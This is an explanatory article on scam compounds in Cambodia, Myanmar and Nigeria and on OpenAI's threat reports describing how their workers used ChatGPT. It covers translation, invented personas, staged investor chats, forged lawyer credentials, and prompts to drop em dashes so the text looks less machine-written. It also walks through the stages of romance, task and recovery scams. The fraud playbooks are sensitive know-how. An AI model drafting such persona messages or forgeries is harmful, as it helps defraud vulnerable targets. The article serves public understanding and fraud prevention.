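# Scam centers in OpenAI's 2025 threat reports: Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria

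## Scam centers and how OpenAI reports on them

A scam center, also called a scam compound, is a site where many workers defraud people online for a criminal group. The industry grew up in Southeast Asia, especially in Cambodia and along Myanmar's borders, and many of the workers are there against their will. In 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published three reports that described fraud networks using ChatGPT. Most of these networks appeared to operate from Cambodia, and others from Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI concluded that scammers were using artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up old schemes, and that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to commit them.

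### Who runs the compounds and who works in them

Wu (2025), in *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry*, traces the industry to the physical and online casinos that Chinese criminal groups ran across Southeast Asia for customers from China, where gambling is illegal. When pandemic travel rules kept those customers away, some online casinos turned to defrauding people around the world. Casinos and scams are still linked. For example, Cambodia revoked 18 casino licenses during its recent campaign against scams.

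A developer typically builds a compound with sleeping quarters, shops and entertainment, then leases the space to various companies, so one address can house several separate operations. Smaller operations use a rented house or one floor of an ordinary office building.

Scam compounds need protection, which partly explains where they are. Wu reports that local elites often protect them. On Myanmar's border with Thailand, the protector is usually the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia affiliated with Myanmar's military and also known as the Karen National Army. Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026), an investigation based largely on satellite images and online material, finds that the sites cluster where weak government, armed groups and cross-border traffic meet. One cluster lies opposite the Thai town of Mae Sot, and another along the border with China. Being near a border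 also helps compounds get supplies. In March 2026, Thai authorities found internet cables running through pipes under the Moei River to the Myanmar side.

Most scam center bosses are Chinese or Taiwanese. The workers once came mainly from Chinese-speaking countries, but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime now counts workers from 56 countries. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and another 100,000 in Cambodia to work on online scams. Wu calls these numbers "estimates at best", and they predate the raids of the past two years.

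Forced labor usually begins with a job advertisement. Recruiters use Facebook, TikTok or Telegram to promise well-paid office work abroad, and smugglers then take the applicant overland or across a river. Operators often confiscate workers' passports when they arrive. Myanmar Witness documents armed guards, electric shocks, food deprivation, sexual violence and the sale of workers from one operator to another. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian whom traffickers took to a center in Myanmar, told the Associated Press (AP) that supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons while he posed online as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. His orders were to make each target fall in love within four days.

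Le (2026), in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*, reports that voluntary applicants increasingly fill scam jobs, some out of desperation and some for the pay. Experienced managers post résumés on the messaging app Telegram that list the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have run. The word "scammer" therefore covers both trafficked workers and the people who profit from their work, and readers can seldom tell from a chat log which of them was typing.

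### The main types of scam

In a romance-baiting scam, also known as "pig butchering", the scammer invents a persona (a false identity with its own biography and writing style) and uses it to build a romantic or friendly relationship with the target through chat. The scammer then boasts of profits from online investment and leads the target to put money into a fake trading platform.

In a task scam, scammers offer high pay for trivial online work, such as liking posts or writing reviews, and show the target a growing balance of "earnings". To withdraw it, the target must pay a deposit or fee, and then usually another.

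In an investment scam, scammers promote a fictitious trading firm or platform and take deposits for investments that do not exist. They often use a professional-looking website, social media advertisements and invented experts.

### What they cost

Figures for American scam losses differ by a factor of about sixteen, depending on whether they include unreported cases. Consumers reported losing more than $12 billion to scams in 2024, a quarter more than the year before, according to figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that OpenAI investigator Jack Stubbs cited in a talk, OpenAI's *Scams in the Age of AI* (2025). The FTC estimates the full loss, including unreported cases, at nearly $200 billion, according to an AP investigation published by DVB as *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). That estimate depends heavily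 on what share of victims the agency assumes did not report their losses.

Neither number covers scam centers alone. The closest figure, which Wu quotes from the US Treasury, is that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams based in Southeast Asia in 2024. This is so close to the FTC's total for all reported fraud that the two were probably counted differently.

### Raids and rebuilding

On 20 October 2025, Myanmar's state media announced a raid on KK Park, one of the best-known compounds on the Thai border, and a demolition campaign followed. *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) compared the government's account with satellite images. Officials counted 413 demolished buildings by 13 December. Images from 4 December showed most of the compound's buildings still wholly or partly intact. The government later announced that all 635 were down by 9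 January 2026.

About 1,500 workers reached Thailand through official channels, out of a workforce that probably numbered in the tens of thousands. Others followed their bosses. One Filipina worker described her company moving dozens of staff, along with computers and Wi-Fi equipment, to a neighboring compound to resume a gold investment scam aimed at older American men. KK Park was only one of around 30 compounds along the Thai border.

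Since then the industry has built more. Satellite analysis by the anti-trafficking group International Justice Mission, reviewed by AP, shows at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar. Satellite images in *妙瓦底电诈园区死灰复燃* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News), show a suspected new site near the border town of Myawaddy that was bare ground in June 2026 and had a cluster of buildings by August. Demolition has continued too, but its effect is doubtful. In June the military announced that it had pulled down 56 high-rises at Shwe Kokko, another large hub, but a resident quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* said that crews had picked buildings "abandoned long ago". In Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*, residents and officials also say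 that the Karen National Army has given scam operators armed escorts from Shwe Kokko to new premises.

Cambodia's campaign is harder to judge. It began in July 2025, and in August 2026 the government declared that no online scam compounds remained in the country. Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) gives official totals through the end of October 2026, including 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention. The South China Morning Post's *Cambodia’s ‘performative’ crackdowns fail to stop scam centres* (2026) reports that Amnesty International counted 86 compounds operating in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier. Amnesty found that the authorities had intervened at only 24 of the 86, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026).

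Amnesty's count predates the August declaration, so it cannot refute it. But as of late September the government had not published a full list of the places it raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026), so outsiders could not match the 972 against the 86. Le says bosses have dispersed to hotels, restaurants and apartments, in Cambodia and abroad. In October 2026 Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners over romance scams run from a rented hotel, with equipment brought from Cambodia. A Vietnamese anti-scam investigator puts the cost of starting a 15-person operation there at under $4,000. Large walled compounds may be giving way to smaller operations that are cheaper to replace.

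### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI began publishing reports on the abuse of its models in February 2024. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda campaigns. Its Intelligence and Investigations team detects abuse, investigates it and bans the accounts involved. When OpenAI writes that it "disrupted" a scam center, it means it closed the center's accounts and often passed information to other companies or the authorities. The center itself may keep operating, and OpenAI notes that large ones very often try to come back.

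Three reports appeared in 2025:

- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), on 21 February
- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the June edition, on 5 June
- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the October edition, on 7 October

OpenAI later put individual case studies on its website and dated them the first day of the month. *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) is dated 1 June and *Scam operations* (2025) is dated 1 October, though both come from the reports above.

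Most cases follow a fixed outline. "Actor" covers who held the accounts and where they seem to have been. "Behavior" covers how they used ChatGPT alongside other tools and platforms. "Completions", the technical term for a model's outputs, covers what they had the model write, and "impact" covers any sign that the operation reached or harmed real people. The October account of scams instead groups several networks by trend, which makes it harder to follow each network from start to finish.

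### What the investigators can and cannot see

OpenAI's evidence is mainly what users typed into ChatGPT and what it produced in reply. Scammers who need a translation paste in their targets' messages as well as their own, so investigators can read both sides of a conversation that took place on WhatsApp or Telegram. Investigators also match outputs to public posts and follow tips from other companies, notably Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp. In two of the 2025 cases, a scam text message reached an OpenAI investigator's phone.

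OpenAI cannot see payments or chats that nobody pasted into the model. In the February romance-baiting case, some conversations mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not tell whether the money had moved. The June report likewise says that a network's true reach was hard to measure because of "limited visibility". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) advises caution about impact because the main evidence is the scammers' own inputs. Those inputs can mislead, since a team leader drafting a progress report for a boss has good reason to exaggerate. The reports therefore give much better evidence of how scammers used ChatGPT than of how much they stole, and they show little of the work scammers did with other companies' models or without AI.

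OpenAI uses "likely originated in" interchangeably with "likely operating from", so the phrase refers to where the users were, not their nationality or who employed them. The company publishes no definition of the phrase and no scale distinguishing "likely" from "very likely" or "highly likely", which it also uses. The February report gives evidence for placing some networks in China, such as prompts in Chinese and activity during mainland business hours. For the Cambodian networks, OpenAI mostly gives only its conclusion. Chinese-language prompts would not be enough to show that a network was in Cambodia, since Chinese-speaking groups run scams in several countries. The February romance-baiting case has better support, because Meta separately traced related activity to a newly established compound in Cambodia.

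### The gray zone and the three stages of a scam

Few of the requests scammers make look criminal by themselves. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. A message asking when a deposit will arrive could come from a landlord, but an account translating fifty such messages a day, under several names and to people in different countries, would look suspicious. Investigators therefore look for patterns of behavior across an account or network rather than judging single exchanges. This spares ordinary users, but patterns take time to form, and scammers can keep getting translations in the meantime.

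OpenAI sorts these patterns by dividing a scam into three stages, which it named in the June report. The "ping" is the first contact, such as a text message, an advertisement or a reply to a stranger's post. The "zing" stirs an emotion that makes the target easier to manipulate. In June this meant enthusiasm; the October report added panic, and the 2026 edition widened it to any strong emotion, including romantic attraction. The "sting" takes money or valuable information. The stages can overlap, as when the first text promises an absurd wage, and the zing can last for weeks of chat. Stubbs told his audience that the three stages help his team see where scammers use AI, and that the team had found them using it at every stage.

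## What the 2025 reports documented

The three reports describe at least seven scam networks: two in February, one in June and four or more in October. The scammers in the February and June cases used ChatGPT mainly for translation. In October, OpenAI again found that most scammers' requests were for simple tasks like translation, though a few groups asked for more elaborate help.

### February: the romance-baiting scam

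OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to operate from Cambodia. The people using them worked mainly in Chinese and wrote to targets in Japanese, English and Chinese. They typically chose men whose public profiles suggested they were over 40, often in the medical professions. The scammers replied to these men's posts on Facebook, X and Instagram, especially posts about golf. Some of the posts were months or years old.

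The scammers used ChatGPT to write public replies of this kind, but they used it more for private chats. They pasted in a target's message to get a Chinese translation, then had their answer translated into Japanese or English. Sometimes they had ChatGPT write the answer, for example in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. They supplied the persona's name, education, job, location and hobbies, and usually mentioned that she dabbled in online investment so that they could raise the subject naturally later.

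From these chats OpenAI reconstructed six steps:

1. The scammer replied publicly to the target's post, often with a question.
2. The two apparently began exchanging direct messages. OpenAI inferred this from the style of the texts, since it could not fully see where the scammers sent them.
3. Often within a few days, the scammer suggested moving to a more secure messaging app, claiming to distrust social media or giving some practical excuse.
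4. The messages became affectionate, then intimate.
5. The scammer boasted of a large profit from foreign exchange, cryptocurrency or gold, often thanks to a relative in finance, and offered to guide the target through the same investment.
6. The scammer persuaded the target to transfer money into a trading app and talked up the "profits". Any attempt to withdraw them met an excuse, such as an unpaid fee.

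OpenAI judged that the scammers had copied at least some of the profile pictures from real models or influencers. Pictures of one American fashion and beauty influencer appeared on both a Facebook account and an X account. When targets asked for photos of the woman they believed they were chatting with, the scammers made excuses.

OpenAI banned the accounts, then shared its findings with other companies. Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) confirms that Meta began investigating with information from OpenAI. Meta traced the activity, which targeted Japanese and Chinese speakers, to what it called a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia". Meta published this in November 2024, so OpenAI had banned the accounts at least two months before publishing its own report. Meta's agreement adds some support because Meta could examine accounts on its own platforms that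 OpenAI could not, but the two companies did not discover the network independently.

Many of the approaches failed. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the public posts drew no response. OpenAI still inferred, from chats about sums in the thousands of dollars, that the scammers had defrauded at least some people, though targets may never have sent some of the money that scammers requested.

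### February: the task scam

The accounts in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) also appeared to operate from Cambodia, but they translated between Urdu and English. OpenAI does not say which side of the conversation used Urdu or where the targets lived. A tip from Meta started the investigation. In the introduction to the February report, OpenAI wrote only that the accounts' activity "may have been connected" to a scam that appeared to come from Cambodia.

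The scammers played two parts. A "recruiter" advertised remote work on job forums, offering rates such as $300 a day plus bonuses for a few hours' work. A "mentor" then contacted interested people and trained them, usually on Telegram. The mentor's messages made up more of the activity than the recruiter's. Meta describes a similar division inside scam centers, where some workers send generic messages to many people and others build trust with anyone who replies. In this case, though, one worker could have played both parts.

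The supposed job was to submit five-star reviews to websites that imitated those of luxury design, fashion and travel brands. Scammers occasionally asked ChatGPT to proofread the sites' text, but OpenAI does not report that they used it to build the sites. If a recruit seemed uneasy, the mentor would say that the company was long established, or claim that they too had once fallen for a scam and knew this job was safe.

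New recruits received a "training account" and a quota of 25 to 35 reviews a day, and saw their earnings rise. The mentor might then offer a rare "special" task with a bigger bonus. Once the balance reached a certain level, the recruit had to pay an "activation fee" to withdraw it. OpenAI does not give the size of the fee, but at $300 a day the balance would pass $2,000 within a week, so even a large fee could seem worth paying.

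If the recruit hesitated, the mentor went from friendly training to unflattering comparisons with more efficient workers and warnings that the recruit would lose the earnings. If necessary, the mentor urged the recruit to borrow from friends or family. Recruits who apparently did pay got more excuses and often a demand for another payment.

OpenAI thought few of these approaches succeeded. Targets were often highly skeptical, and in some messages the mentor asked why a recruit had stopped replying. But some conversations, along with reports elsewhere online, suggested that at least some victims had put in their own money.

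### June: Operation "Wrong Number"

Operation "Wrong Number" was another task scam, again likely run from Cambodia, but in more languages. Its operators used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and at least six other languages, including English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda (spoken mainly in Rwanda), German and Haitian Creole. As in February, they translated each target's messages into Chinese and their own replies into the target's language.

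The name comes from a text message that the network sent to apparently random British mobile numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator. Dreazen (2025), in *Event Recap*, writes that Jack Stubbs received a text "from a Cambodian number" promising easy money for "simple tasks". This was probably the same message, since Stubbs works from London. A Cambodian number would be a rare public clue to the network's location. But in the talk Dreazen was summarizing, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Stubbs spoke of a Cambodian operation and did not mention a Cambodian number.

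ChatGPT wrote the text, which directed people to WhatsApp. Anyone who responded there was soon talking to a "mentor" on Telegram. According to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025), scam centers move people between platforms so that each company sees only a small part of the scam. The first messages on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from ChatGPT, and OpenAI describes them as routine lines that would suit any conversation. Scammers could reuse those without a model. Targets' questions were less predictable, and the scammers needed to translate them.

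One of the network's offers was more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok. OpenAI's investigators found sellers on online marketplaces charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, or under one cent each, so the network was offering more than 500 times the market price. No business could recover that cost by reselling the likes. Public reporting cited by OpenAI suggests that some of the supposed employers funded the payments by charging new recruits substantial joining fees, and passed on just enough to keep existing "employees" interested.

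The network also claimed to represent companies in stock trading and scooter rental, repeatedly using the names Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co (LSSC). The operators mixed instructions about the work with encouraging messages about pay and bonuses. Some recruits received a small payment early on, which made the job look real. The scammers pressed others to bring in new members, sometimes by hosting a dinner. At least once, a user asked ChatGPT to write an entire conversation in which several invented people discussed their earnings. Stubbs adds that the scammers sent fake screenshots of a target's earnings.

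The scammers then demanded money from recruits, who might have to pay a deposit, a "handling fee" or a supposed tax. The deposit could reach several hundred dollars soon after they joined. In another version, recruits bought cryptocurrency and sent it to a "merchant" with a promise of repayment. In one Telegram message, the scammers asked for only £20.

In August 2025 Meta said that it and OpenAI had disrupted these scams and linked them to a criminal scam center in Cambodia. Meta attributed the paid likes, the scooter scheme and offers of cryptocurrency investments to the same center. It did not publish the evidence for the link or say where in Cambodia the center was.

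Some "employees" demanded refunds in the chats, which is the best sign of harm in this case because people rarely ask for money back unless they have paid it. OpenAI also saw apparently genuine users defending the companies on social media. These users may have received small payments and not yet tried to withdraw a large sum.

### October: fake investors and office work

The October account covers networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and it rarely specifies languages. OpenAI does not explain how it found most of them, though it says that exchanging information with Meta helped investigations at both companies.

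Groups in Cambodia and Nigeria ran typical investment scams. Their supposed trading experts used social media to invite people into private chat groups, where the scammers promised large profits without risk. The groups used ChatGPT to translate and write messages, produce material for the fake firms' websites and social media accounts, and answer basic research questions. Stubbs gives the example of looking up what a teacher in a certain country might earn in a year.

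One Cambodian network used ChatGPT to create many of its fictional characters. It asked for detailed biographies of investment experts and of employees at fake trading firms, then for social media messages in those characters' voices. Often the scammers pasted in what seemed to be a message from a target and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation in character. In these exchanges, ChatGPT composed the replies as well as translating them.

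A second Cambodian network used ChatGPT to write text messages, which it sent in bulk to American phone numbers. Once again, one reached an OpenAI investigator. It invited the recipient to a WhatsApp group whose name resembled that of a legitimate investment firm. Anyone who joined would soon see about half a dozen accounts discussing investments. One posed as the expert, and the others posed as investors with varying confidence and experience.

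The scammers had made up the whole discussion. They translated all the speakers' lines from Chinese together, which made the staging much easier to recognize in ChatGPT than it would have been in the group. OpenAI does not say whether a person or an AI model wrote the Chinese original. Eventually the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer invest too. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the network began generating messages that blamed a competitor for falsely reporting them. The OpenAI investigator also received one of these messages.

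The Nigerian network also asked how to advertise to wealthy people in Latin America while avoiding social media platforms' restrictions.

A scam center that OpenAI considers "highly likely" to have been in Myanmar used ChatGPT to commit fraud and to run its office. Staff used it to organize schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage the center's accounts. The dormitory assignments suggest that workers lived on site, as they do in the large compounds. OpenAI does not name the site or estimate how many people worked there.

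Some users at the center asked about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams. OpenAI does not say whether these users were trafficked or working willingly.

Some scammers also tried to hide their use of AI. Cambodian networks told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, the long dashes that many readers had come to see as a sign of machine-written text. In its summary of the October report, OpenAI is less definite about one network, which either asked the model to omit the dashes or seems to have deleted them by hand before posting.

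Unlike the February and June cases, the October scam cases have no section on impact. OpenAI describes what these networks were trying to do, but reports no refund demands, sums of money or other signs that a particular target paid.

### Evidence of losses

OpenAI could not verify payments, and the chats it saw are a poor guide to how often the scams worked. People who ignored the first message gave the scammers nothing to translate, so the chats leave out many failures. A target who stayed in touch for weeks could generate hundreds of requests. The chats therefore overrepresent people who were at least partly deceived, which makes the number of rejections in them more striking.

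Action 9's *Investors claim they lost big money*, a report by an Orlando television station's consumer team, found at least 70 complaints about LSSC, one of the company names in the June case, to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organization. Claimed losses totaled $365,000, or about $5,200 per complaint. One Florida investor, Bernard Blake, said he had put in around $12,000 and could no longer withdraw it. According to WPXI's *BBB warns of nationwide pyramid scheme tied to fraudulent electric scooter company*, reports came from 17 states, and individual losses ranged from $1,000 to $55,000, matching the investment levels LSSC offered.

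On 23 June 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI published the case, Canada's British Columbia Securities Commission urged "extreme caution" in a notice titled *Lightning Shared Scooter Co., Ltd* (2025) and said that the company was not registered in the province.

These losses are self-reported, and nobody has tied them to the ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI found that Chinese-speaking users, likely in Cambodia, had generated messages in LSSC's name, but it did not independently establish what LSSC was. Much of the recruiting happened in person. Action 9 describes presentations, an office in Orlando and a cluster of victims at one church, and WPXI reports that friends and relatives brought investors in. Many of the people who complained may therefore never have received a message that ChatGPT wrote or translated.

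Action 9 found a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggesting that about $49 million had gone into a trading company. That company appeared to be connected to the platform through which people invested in LSSC. The filing does not establish how much of the money came from victims or how much they lost. OpenAI gives no total for any of the networks.

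## Did AI change the scams or only speed them up?

OpenAI says scammers mostly used ChatGPT to carry out old tricks faster. Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), from a joint investigation with PBS's FRONTLINE, describes "a revolution in the scam industry". OpenAI and the AP agree on many of the facts, including that scam workers use AI models to translate and write chat messages, which lets each worker reach more people. They disagree about whether a large enough gain in scale amounts to a different kind of fraud, and whether AI can run a whole scam without human workers.

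### The case for old playbooks

In his 2025 talk for OpenAI, Jack Stubbs said that most of the activity his team had disrupted was about "fitting AI into an existing scam playbook". Scammers mostly wanted to write messages faster, translate them into more languages and automate repetitive work. OpenAI had found only isolated cases of the deepfakes that he said people often associate with AI scams, such as a video call from someone who looks and sounds exactly like their boss.

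The 2025 cases fit this description. A gang with enough bilingual staff could have run any of the task scams without AI.

OpenAI also argues that reaching the right people matters more than good text. In its February 2026 report, it judges that how a scam is distributed plays a significant role in its success, "regardless of the degree to which the operation used AI". Some scammers send bulk text messages to random numbers, while others buy advertisements aimed at a chosen group. The report's clearest evidence comes from propaganda campaigns, in which some AI-generated social media posts received tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

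This argument has two gaps. First, OpenAI investigates scams that used its models, so it has no scams run without AI to compare them with. Distribution may explain why one AI-assisted scam did better than another, but not how much AI helped both. Second, view counts measure only the first contact, while the scammers in the 2025 cases used ChatGPT mostly in the long private chats that followed.

Stubbs called the everyday uses of AI that speed up scams "more worrying", in some ways, than the deepfakes people imagine.

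### The case for a deeper change

A romance-baiting scam takes weeks of conversation in a language the target reads easily. Without good translation, a gang needs workers who write that language well, which limits both the countries it can target and the people it can put to work. AI translation loosens both limits. In *Deceptive by Design*, an investigation for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) concludes that scam operators can now recruit workers regardless of the languages they speak.

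AI may also change which targets are worth the effort. A gang probably wouldn't hire a fluent Kinyarwanda speaker to pursue a few small deposits in Rwanda, but those deposits become worth pursuing if translation costs almost nothing. The operators of "Wrong Number" did translate into Kinyarwanda.

Google Translate dates from 2006, long before ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can have made the difference only if they offer something that earlier translation software did not. Scam workers describe chatbots providing local idiom, a consistent tone and plausible answers to unexpected questions, which would meet that condition.

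### What scam workers describe

In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, says that a recruitment agency promised him customer service work in Bangkok, and that kidnappers took him from the airport to KK Park, where he spent four months. He worked in a room with hundreds of other forced laborers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT. He targeted American real estate agents, finding them through their advertisements on property websites and posing as a wealthy investor. His bosses expected him to get at least two agents a day to deposit money.

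ChatGPT helped Okindo pose as a cattle rancher from Texas or a soybean producer from Alabama and use local expressions. When an agent asked him about cryptocurrency or a town's housing market, he pasted the question into the chatbot and used its answer. English is an official language in Kenya, so Okindo probably needed little translation, but he did need to sound American and know what a rich American investor would know.

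Okindo's account also supports OpenAI's view, because the plan for the scam came from his bosses, who gave workers scripts that set out how it should develop over a week, including when to discuss property and when to bring up cryptocurrency. But he says he also used ChatGPT to improvise new approaches, some of which worked on people who had already lost money to fraud.

Reuters could not verify all the details of his account. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from scam compounds, and the outline of his story matched what about a dozen other forced laborers had told Reuters. A Burmese man who was forced to work as a scammer in 2022 said ChatGPT let him woo dozens of targets at once with poems and flirtatious messages, and that its writing made them trust him more.

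A larger set of interviews suggests that such use was routine. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the rest included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Insiders also described strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the 34 are not a random sample of scam workers.

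Workers routinely used ChatGPT to translate, rewrite rough drafts in a particular style (such as "upper-class professional"), and draft replies from the chat history. Older translation software could only translate. More ambitious uses, such as having a model answer several targets at once, were still at the pilot stage.

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the Indian whom traffickers took to a center in Myanmar, targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, according to records he smuggled out to the Associated Press. His native language is Malayalam, and his targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a dairy farmer in Georgia and a widowed tailor in Kurdistan. He said that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles.

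Fifty thousand people a month is more than 1,600 a day, so most can't have received much more than an opening message. The number measures how many people one worker could contact, not how many answered or paid. It is still hard to see how one Malayalam speaker could have covered those countries without translation software.

### Software made for the trade

Koorimannil used software that other companies had built on top of American AI models, rather than using ChatGPT directly. The AP investigated such software with C4ADS. Scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines described two sets of tools, KT Smart Translation and the 007TG suite. C4ADS then studied the sellers' websites, domain registrations and Telegram channels, as well as a job ad seeking a programmer to build one of the tools. It also downloaded selected tools and inspected their code to see which AI models they used.

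As Di Girolamo describes it, KT Smart Translation lets a user log in to accounts on 14 social media platforms and chat in more than 100 languages, using ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL and South Korea's Papago to translate. Chinese-speaking overseers can have the recorded chats translated at any time. KT also includes a roleplay chatbot powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot retains what the user tells it about a profession and uses it to suggest replies, so a worker with little education could pose as a specialist.

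One of the 007TG tools, SCRM Champion, brings conversations from 15 platforms onto one screen, generates automated replies and tracks each target much as a sales team tracks a customer. Workers can check whether a colleague has already contacted someone and pass promising targets on. Another tool, CloudSeven, takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and gives managers AI-generated reports on their behavior. Its code can connect to more than 20 AI models and providers, including American, French and Chinese ones, so a customer who loses access to one can switch to another.

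Code can show what a tool can do, but not how often scammers used each function or whether it helped them steal more. C4ADS could not tell which OpenAI models SCRM Champion used because the program's code was encrypted. It also could not determine which AI models, if any, ran CloudSeven's monitoring component. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* notes that the software also has legitimate uses.

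The AP also reports that scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments by the company TRM Labs. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of harms involving AI, reports that payment records linked 007TG to at least four scam networks that together received at least $75 million. The records do not show how much of that money the software helped to bring in. Rich scam networks can afford more software, so the link is weak evidence that the software increased their income.

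007TG dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and shut down in December 2025. Its history is consistent with either view. The company was already in business when it added AI models to its products, as OpenAI's account would predict. But by the end it was selling translation, automated replies and worker surveillance together to anyone who could pay in cryptocurrency.

### OpenAI's cases of 2026

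In OpenAI's later cases, scammers gave AI a larger role. The February 2026 report describes a network, "Date Bait", that combined ordinary ChatGPT accounts with an automated chatbot. The chatbot ran through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI called the combination unusual and judged that the network very likely operated from Cambodia.

The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fictitious escort and dating service, "Klub Romantis", and used keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining" to target Indonesian men interested in luxury. The advertisements linked to the chatbot, which posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him on to Telegram. There, both human workers using ChatGPT and automated software talked to him and steered him to a fake dating platform.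 The platform showed a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented customers on their prizes.

A human "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the target to complete "missions", each costing more than the last. In one mission the target might put down a deposit for a hotel, and in others he might pay for a VIP card or back a woman in a contest. The scammers called the final payment the "kill" and had ChatGPT produce daily reports estimating each target's "kill" value.

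OpenAI judged that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggested that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI considers the targeted advertisements a key reason people responded, which supports its point about distribution. The chatbot is harder to describe as an old method, because it talked to everyone who responded and passed them on, which scam centers normally have people do.

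The second Cambodian network in the report, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators invented at least six law firms, impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and promised to recover the losses. They told victims that the International Criminal Court was supervising the work and that they would owe no fees until all their money was recovered. Then they asked for deposits, consultation charges or a 15% "service fee".

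The operators used ChatGPT most often for translation, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. They also used OpenAI's models to make fake bar association cards and attorney registration records, along with confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. Recovery scams existed before these models, but the models let operators sound professional and forge supporting documents with less skill than this once took.

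OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a third case, a network likely based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. OpenAI investigated it after a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and its members also posed as police officers collecting fines. They generated images of passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. Conversations suggested that the network had targeted hundreds of people and that some had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not confirm the losses.

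The same network used ChatGPT to manage its workers. Users created advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. They also kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. The Myanmar center in the October 2025 report had also used ChatGPT for office work.

### When more becomes different

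OpenAI is right that none of these cases involves a new kind of scam. Fake lovers, fake lawyers and fake investments all existed before AI chatbots. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) largely agrees, finding "not necessarily new scam typologies" but more scalable and effective versions of existing ones. But it also estimates that one operator can now run hundreds of simultaneous conversations that once required a full team. If that is accurate, AI affects how many workers a gang needs as well as how fast they work.

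TRM Labs sells investigation software, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as large. Its most quoted figure is a roughly 13-fold rise since 2022 in the share of scam reports where AI was part of the scam. This includes scams that only advertise AI, such as fake "AI trading" bots, as well as those in which scammers used AI to deceive victims. But victims often fail to notice that a scammer used AI, which would make the count too low.

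Which description fits better depends on the purpose. The plots are still familiar, so banks and consumer groups can keep warning people never to pay a fee to release earnings, though telling them to look out for clumsy English no longer works. But "the same scam, only faster" leaves out the main change for a farmer in Georgia whom few scammers could previously have written to. The evidence for this wider reach is fairly strong, because it comes from workers, software code and OpenAI's own cases. The evidence that AI raised a scam center's income is much weaker, because none of these investigations compares a center's income before and after its workers began using AI.

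### Tests of AI-written deception

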